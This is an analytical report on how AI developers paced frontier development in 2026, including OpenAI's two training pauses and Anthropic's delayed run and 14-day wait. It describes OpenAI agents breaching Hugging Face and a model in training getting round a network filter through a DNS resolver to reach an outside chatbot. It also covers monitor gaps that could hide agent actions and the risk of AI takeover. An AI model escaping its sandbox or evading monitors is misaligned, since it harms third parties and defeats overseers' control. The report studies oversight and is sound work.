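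The reviewers' independence was in dispute from the start. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR had asked developers for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on its access. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs were right to let evaluators in, but that they had not given the full access they had promised because they were protecting their intellectual property.

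Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. It also requires its evaluators to be financially independent of the company and expert enough to recognise a misleading test, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that evaluators without government backing will come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. He expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, and expects Anthropic's investors to be funding them if their pay is equal.

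These are good reasons to doubt an evaluator's conclusion that a model is safe, a verdict that requires a lot of judgement. Checking a pause is simpler, because a training run has either stopped or not, and an evaluator that got this wrong would be easy to discredit later. METR could also announce that it had lost access, which would warn other developers. For this to work, the agreement would have to prevent a company from redacting the fact that a run was continuing. Anthropic considers details of its training and computing power commercially sensitive.

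### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

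The Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. The Accord also demands less than Amodei's first step, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without being based in its offices. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could both comply and have no comparable evidence about each other.

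The companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but they cannot check the September endorsements in this way. The deadlines bring a slowdown closer only by getting companies used to outside inspection.

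### Washington and Beijing

Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI wins". On 4 October he created a federal task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

China's state-run *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei gave grounds for this reading by asking for a slowdown and stricter chip controls in the same essay. The researchers at Fudan had already noted that Anthropic's June proposal would work only if both countries took part, and doubted that any major state would voluntarily restrict itself.

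Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington in late September. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. The two governments established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the channel from the Chinese side.

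Neither country agreed to limit anything, so the result falls short of even the easiest of Amodei's four agreements. A channel for incidents could still make later agreements more likely. If Chinese officials learned of an accident like the attack on Hugging Face directly from the Americans, they might take the danger more seriously, which Sinha thinks is the most important change.

### A halt required by law

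Congress could stop American developers without their agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders has been pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, which Berkowitz presents as the extreme alternative that the companies hoped to avoid by limiting themselves. Under such a law, no American developer could gain by continuing while the others stopped, and the companies would run no antitrust risk.

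A compulsory halt would not solve the problem of China, and Amodei's cap would apply to it as much as to a voluntary one. Supporters can cite ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could probably regulate alone and keep its lead, but that analysis covers slower development and delayed releases, not a complete stop. A president who wants to leave AI where it is would also be unlikely to sign the bill. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests less direct methods, such as making companies pay for the risks they create or restricting the electricity and water available to data centres.

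### Are the companies sincere?

On 1 June, three days before it proposed the option of a pause, Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Five days after the proposal, it released Fable 5. The AI researcher Gary Marcus concluded that the company wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", quoted in Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*. Sacks accused it of asking the government "to save us from... you".

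Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and did not delay its sale of shares. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Common standards could also preserve the existing ranking of companies, since smaller developers would struggle to meet requirements based on the leaders' practices.

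Sinha points out that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in March does not fit well with the theory that the company is trying to control its regulator. The July statement is also hard to explain as Anthropic's scheme, because the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. A company can also be right about a danger while profiting from the warning. Its motives matter less when people don't have to take its word for the evidence, and METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face independently.

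Endorsing a joint slowdown, like promising to stop if others do, requires no sacrifice until the others act. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" and said that Musk would never slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Musk endorsed the plan three months later but gave nothing up, so his endorsement did not prove Giansiracusa wrong. In September, Sacks proposed a better test by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. OpenAI had already halted some training in August, and Anthropic postponed its next large training run in November.

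Even those decisions may have cost little money. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, which suggests investors did not expect it to be expensive.

### The case for a treaty to halt development

Other critics take the danger more seriously than Amodei does and think slowing down is not enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that humanity could probably survive the misuse of AI, even for mass surveillance or police-state oppression, but might not survive AI capable of permanently taking power from people. Such a system could kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The paper therefore proposes an international agreement to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely.

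The disagreement is about what a year or two of extra research could achieve. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and expects the extra time to greatly reduce the risk. If he is wrong, a slower pace would only delay the disaster a little, whereas a halt that depends on evidence of safety would continue. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei has not explained why he believes developers can build AI safely, or why he would find out in time if they could not.

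A halt would have serious drawbacks. People would go without medicines and other benefits that more advanced AI might bring, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. If the test for resuming were too strict, or governments used the inspectors' powers for other purposes, the halt could do lasting harm.

A complete ban on large training runs would be easier to police than a speed limit in one respect. Finding a large run would prove a violation of the ban, while under a speed limit an inspector would also have to work out how fast the run is improving AI. Inspectors would still need to find hidden runs and distinguish training from ordinary use. Governments could build these capabilities before deciding whether to order a halt, so supporters of a treaty need much of the same equipment that the July signatories asked for.

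## OpenAI's pause in training in 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice in 2026, without waiting for a law or treaty to require it or for a competitor to pause too. Both times, its agents had escaped from a closed research environment onto the internet. OpenAI had not said in advance that such an escape would lead to a pause, and it decided on its own when to resume training.

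### Two pauses, not one

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each job before letting it resume. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

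Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the pause in *TIME* on 18 August, the day OpenAI announced it. By then the two weeks were over. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, called it an "indefinite training halt". That was partly right. The largest run and a significant number of other jobs involving Astra still had no restart date, but smaller-scale training had resumed. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and was still holding back some small experimental runs on 1 September.

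OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. Soon afterwards, Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a pause with its rivals, but the next pause was unrelated. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, using only stored copies of web pages. When its searches failed, it tried to contact a public chatbot. A filter blocked direct access, so the model sent its questions through a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones.

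OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to its other most capable models. It has said it will not resume training the model that escaped, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. Other work restarted on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

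*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports two pauses in less than three months. OpenAI's statement of 30 November mentions only the September pause, so a reader could easily mistake the two for a single event.

| | July pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The attack on Hugging Face, and later signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | A model in training reached an outside chatbot |
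| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and some internal use | All training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| What continued | Work that passed the new security checks, and smaller runs after the two weeks | Work on less capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, until 28 August for the largest run, and longer for some small runs | 11 days, counted from the incident |
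| News of the restart | 1 September for the largest run, four days later | 23 October, 22 days later |

The 11-day pause reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* began the day OpenAI stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided on the wider halt afterwards and announced it on 25 September, so most of the work stopped for between six and 11 days.

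The scope of the September pause is not entirely clear. According to OpenAI's report, the halt on running models covered only uses with tools, but Micah Carroll, who leads the company's preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that "all inference" (running models, as opposed to training them) of the most capable models had stopped. OpenAI's later announcement referred to internal inference, so the halt does not seem to have affected customers.

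OpenAI has not said which models counted as the most capable or how much computing power stood idle. It is also unclear whether pretraining stopped. The two-week halt in July applied to reinforcement learning. The phrase "all other training" in September should include pretraining, but the October announcement mentioned only the return of reinforcement learning and internal use. If pretraining continued, OpenAI was still building its next base model during the pause and lost much less time than "pause" suggests.

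### Incidents as triggers

An incident is harder to dispute than a test result because it has already happened outside the laboratory. But it comes after the safeguards have failed, and it can trigger a pause only if somebody notices it and takes it seriously.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, more than three weeks after the alert.

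OpenAI then wrote a stricter rule. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on duty in June did not have to show that an alarm was false before continuing.

The September incident was an early test of the new arrangements. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and in the confusion nobody stopped the run for about two and a half hours. This was far better than in July, but if the alert belonged to the most serious class, it was still five times the 30-minute limit.

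Outsiders are less able to notice an incident. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, much of which it found only by reviewing old records. Transluce, an AI research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about this. A promise to pause after "a serious incident" would therefore leave a developer with considerable freedom to decide whether to pause, since it usually learns of the incident first and judges how serious it is.

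OpenAI's explanation of the September pause suggests a narrower trigger. The company's safety case (a written argument that an activity is safe enough) had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false. A developer could publish such assumptions before training starts and promise to stop any work that depends on one that fails. Outsiders would then know what should cause a pause, although they would still need a way to learn of the failure.

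### Did OpenAI's own framework require it?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not explain why the July pause began. It requires a halt in development only at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI first judged that Astra might be at that level on 7 August, after it had stopped training. Astra had also taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The framework does help explain why some work on Astra stayed paused through August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development because of its cyberattack capabilities. But OpenAI did not confirm that Astra was Critical until 1 September, four days after restarting the largest run, and it announced that day that its safeguards were good enough for release. So OpenAI never publicly regarded a model as Critical and its safeguards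 as inadequate at the same time.

The case that OpenAI had a duty to pause is stronger for September. By then it had a confirmed Critical model and was training later versions of it, and the framework requires adequate safeguards during development as well as at release. The escape showed that the network controls were inadequate. If the paused work involved models at the Critical level, the framework probably required a halt. OpenAI has not said whether the model that escaped had reached that level, and it cited the failure of its safety case as the reason for the pause.

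### Who decided when to restart

The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* noted in August that there was no outside party to judge the slowdown, and none appeared later. OpenAI had said its September pause would end only after it closed the gap and did further red-teaming. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, asked at the time whether the company would look for the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and start again.

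Besides repairing the fault, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and resumed training. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, and acknowledged that future models may find other gaps.

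This is a reasonable test for restarting, but OpenAI designed, ran and graded it itself. On 22 October, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Training had resumed three weeks before the report. If METR had checked the fixes first, the pause might have lasted longer, but competitors would have had a much better reason to believe in it.

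### What the pauses cost

None of OpenAI's main competitors joined the July pause. Anthropic said that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

They gave no figure. The best evidence that pausing set OpenAI back comes from the earlier pause. Fortune (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause and partly because the company spent extra time on safety. Top-ranked models typically hold their place for about seven weeks, so a delay of a few weeks is a real loss.

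The new safeguards may take more computing time from OpenAI than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. A fixed stock of chips used only to run and monitor these models would therefore produce about a sixth less, equivalent to losing two months of every year. The two-week and 11-day pauses totaled less than four weeks.

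The only public evidence that the September pause set OpenAI back is the 11 days and the loss of one model. No rival visibly pulled ahead as a result, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagship models within ten days of one another in November. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Earlier in September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because existing ones were using Astra so heavily. Chips that were not training models might have served customers instead, though OpenAI has not said whether they did. The pause probably did set OpenAI back, but no public evidence shows that it did so by much, and OpenAI had a reason to stress the setback because it was asking competitors to accept common limits.

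### Perplexity as a common measure

Altman and Brockman proposed shared capability thresholds that no developer would cross before showing that its safeguards were sufficient, so a company would not fall behind for being careful. Their preferred main measure of capability was perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the token that really came next. If those probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the log-perplexity is

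*L* = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)/*n*,

and the perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. Lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens and a model gave the right ones 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. Its log-perplexity is 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8, so it was as unsure as someone choosing among 2.8 equally likely options. A better model that gave each token 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

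Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on a sample of the company's code that it keeps out of training. For each score, the third column of the table shows the probability the model would have assigned to each correct token if it had assigned the same probability to all of them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equivalent probability | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
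| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what models can do, and nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki thinks this is a reason to watch perplexity. Tests of particular skills soon become too easy, and they miss abilities that nobody thought to test for. He also expects that AI could produce many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as early as 2027, faster than monitoring could improve. His example of a milestone that would let developers cross the first limit is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

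### What a perplexity limit would miss

Pachocki himself names four difficulties. One is that laboratories train on different data and test on different texts, so their scores are not directly comparable. They also divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss (the sum of the −ln *p* terms) of 200. The log-perplexity is 0.80 for a model that splits the passage into 250 tokens and 1.00 for one that splits it into 200.

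Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by the length of the text instead, which would give both models the same result. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and divided it in the same way. A common limit would need a test text that no participant had trained on, preferably one chosen by an outsider. Developers would also have an unusual incentive to score badly. If the test consisted of code, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining to stay within the limit, then teach the model to program later.

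Longer reasoning is a more serious gap. Letting a model reason at length before it answers makes it drastically more capable but, as Pachocki acknowledges, does not lower its perplexity. thezvi points out that OpenAI's own perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including the first reasoning models.

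The other two difficulties affect where to put the limit. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, so one cannot tell from a score what a model can do. Some text is also unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and nobody knows how low the score can go. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining error. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only about 17%. A limit of 0.68 could therefore permit a modest improvement or a very large one.

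Perplexity still has an advantage over incidents as a shared trigger, because developers can measure it during pretraining, before a model has tools or a network to attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for limits of this kind. An evaluator inside a company could also check it fairly easily. Limiting how far each developer may improve on its own last model would be one way to avoid the comparison problem, but it would favor whichever developer was already ahead.

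A perplexity limit would not have caused either of OpenAI's pauses. Both followed containment failures in models that had already finished pretraining, and a model well within the limit could escape in the same way. To pause together in such cases, developers would also need to agree on rules for incidents, including who must report them and which ones require the other developers to stop.

The proposal also makes restraint depend on competitors, which OpenAI's own pauses did not. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement of 30 November does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that crossed it. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it. This commitment is unconditional in form, but it has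 no trigger, so nobody could tell when OpenAI had to act on it. OpenAI could set a trigger without waiting for its rivals, for instance by promising to stop pretraining at 0.70 until outside evaluators confirm that they can monitor the model.

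## Anthropic's delayed training run and 14-day waiting period

On 30 November 2026, the day OpenAI asked for limits that every developer would share, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. None of these measures depended on what competitors did, and Anthropic alone would decide how long they lasted.

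### What stopped and what could continue

Anthropic will start pretraining at least six weeks later than planned. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted Anthropic's actions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which may slow its research more than the release pause does.

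| Measure | What stops | What can continue | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The large run for the next model | Smaller-scale pretraining research and safety work | January, unless Anthropic extends it |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of models already on the market | When Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research on future models | Safety work with the new model, and research with older ones | After 14 days, for each new model |

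Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, along with Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organisations can use. Customers therefore had a three-week-old flagship model when Amodei announced the release pause, and the pause will cost Anthropic little until it has a better model ready to sell.

Anthropic wanted the extra time mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic has described tightly restricted computing clusters that should make its model designs harder to steal. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security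 issues in its internal systems, though that number does not measure their severity or how many remain.

Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Anthropic now assesses the risks before each more powerful training run, and its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the assessment. That officer, Sam McCandlish, is a company co-founder, so the people deciding whether to restart also have a large stake in the next model.

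### Why a wait limits self-improvement

Anthropic's models already do part of the work of building later ones. The company asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. Amodei believes that no model can yet build its successor without people, but that one may soon be able to.

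If the first model in a series takes 120 days to build and each model halves the time needed for the next, ten models are finished in about 240 days. The last takes under six hours, and nobody has time to study one model before it has built another. A 14-day wait between models would stretch the series to about a year, a 60-day wait to 780 days, and a 90-day wait to 1,050 days. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

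A simpler calculation assumes that the work takes the same time for every model. If each model needs *T* days of work and the wait is *w* days, a developer completes

365/(*T* + *w*)

cycles a year, and the wait cuts the rate by *w*/(*T* + *w*).

| Days of work per model | Cycles a year with no wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 (10% fewer) | 2.0 (33% fewer) | 1.7 (43% fewer) |
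| 45 | 8.1 | 6.2 (24% fewer) | 3.5 (57% fewer) | 2.7 (67% fewer) |
| 14 | 26.1 | 13.0 (50% fewer) | 4.9 (81% fewer) | 3.5 (87% fewer) |

The middle row may be closest to Anthropic's recent pace. It finished training three internal models in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But a developer can work on several models at once, so the time between two models may be much shorter than the time spent developing either. The pace in the last row would require far more automation than exists today.

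A 14-day wait therefore affects a developer little while research is slow but a great deal once it is fast. With this wait, one model's improvements can feed into the next at most about 26 times a year, however fast research becomes. A 60-day wait lowers that limit to six times a year, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four.

The percentages in the table are upper bounds because they are calculated as if no work were done during the wait. In practice, people and older models keep working on the successor. If they work at a fraction *f* of the speed they would reach with the new model's help, the cycle takes *T* + (1 − *f*)*w* days, provided they do not finish before the wait ends. With 120 days of work, a 60-day wait and *f* at 0.5, a cycle takes 150 days instead of 180, and the rate falls by 20% instead of 33%. With a 14-day wait and *f* at 0.8, the rate falls by about 2%, so Anthropic's rule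 probably slows the company very little at present.

The rule's effect will also depend on how Anthropic defines its terms. The rule covers new models that advance the frontier, so Anthropic has to decide whether a slightly improved version of an existing model counts. It also has to decide what counts as safety work, which the rule exempts. A study of why a model makes mistakes, for example, could improve both its safety and its abilities. An evaluator inside the company could easily check whether Anthropic waited 14 days, but would need access to research plans to check whether work qualified for the exemption.

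### How much AI already speeds up Anthropic

METR tried to measure how far this process had gone. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining data on training and computing power, scores of unreleased models, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

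The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. An earlier figure of 1.7, in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out new unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Looking only at released models could therefore miss part of the acceleration.

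METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with much uncertainty. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. The rate without AI would be 1.2, so progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

Employees using the most capable internal model gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. Engineers who write code faster may still have to wait for training runs to finish, for example.

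The benchmark evidence may overstate the acceleration, because the index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually quickly, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, automating more of the research could soon speed up progress further. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent this in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

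Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

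The exact figure matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of progress. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it called exceeding two "plausible", although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

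METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading METR's second report, on the acceleration itself, Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But if AI multiplies progress by only 1.7, as in the rough calculation above, Anthropic could argue that it has not crossed the threshold. The company had promised its own analysis within weeks. Even if Anthropic had clearly crossed the threshold, its February policy would require a delay only in the situations it describes, so the company may well have done more in November than the policy required.

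### From a company's rule to a law

Amodei's November essay also outlines a federal law with five principles, most of which Anthropic has begun to follow in a weaker form. The fifth, pacing, would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

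| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before each frontier training run, and disclosure of serious incidents | Its own officer approves an assessment before more powerful runs |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release | Outsiders test and review, but cannot block a release |
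| Embedded evaluators | Lasting access at every frontier developer | METR has had staff inside since October |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment past a threshold without better safeguards | One delayed run and a pause in general releases |

The pacing principle closely resembles the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but would also apply to its American competitors. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument that it could not keep such a promise alone. The strictest part of the plan therefore depends on Congress, and Anthropic can relax the parts it has adopted at any time.

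The same reasoning could explain why Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but adopted 14. A developer that takes 120 days per model could slow by up to a third if it waited 60 days and its rivals didn't. The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep releasing models. Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic could commit to a longer wait by promising, for example, to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google do.

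A law would not bind Chinese developers. If a 60-day wait slowed American progress by a third, and Chinese developers kept their present pace, a seven-month American lead would disappear in 21 months. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to slow China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees and considers the lead safer than Amodei does.

Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm. thezvi supports both points but doubts the assessments and tests would have much effect. He thinks a developer that wanted to mislead the public could write a risk report that met the requirements but revealed little. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one framework for California's law and keeps another as its real policy.

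### What competitors did during the delay

In June, Anthropic argued that a halt by one company would change who leads but achieve little else. Its own delay is a small test of that argument, and no leading competitor appears to have matched it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. Google employee Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and OpenAI had resumed frontier training in October after its own pause.

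The timing does not support the conclusion that competitors sped up because Anthropic slowed down. Anthropic first made the delay public in late October, in the prospectus for its share sale. Google had already begun its series of releases, and a model that went on sale in November had almost certainly finished pretraining before Anthropic's delay began.

The delay cannot have affected Anthropic's products yet either. A model that started pretraining in November would still have needed weeks or months of training, then refinement and testing, before it went on sale. If customers moved from Claude to Gemini in December, they might have been responding to prices, Google's new models or Claude's usage limits, but not to the absence of a model that would still have been in development. The release pause could have an earlier effect, but Fable 5.2 was so new that a few weeks of usage figures would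 be weak evidence of it.

Better evidence should come in 2027, when the delayed model is ready. If a rival releases something clearly stronger in the six weeks before it appears, Anthropic may have lost the lead because of the delay. If several companies take turns in first place as usual, any effect will be hard to detect. The more important question for public safety is how much the delay raised the chance that a less careful developer would overtake Anthropic, which is the quantity used in the break-even formula.

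### Was it restraint or a late start?

Some critics doubted that Anthropic had given anything up. One wrote on X that the company had missed its schedule and presented the delay as "heroic moral restraint". The timing gave them some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later. The shares closed 15.9% higher that day.

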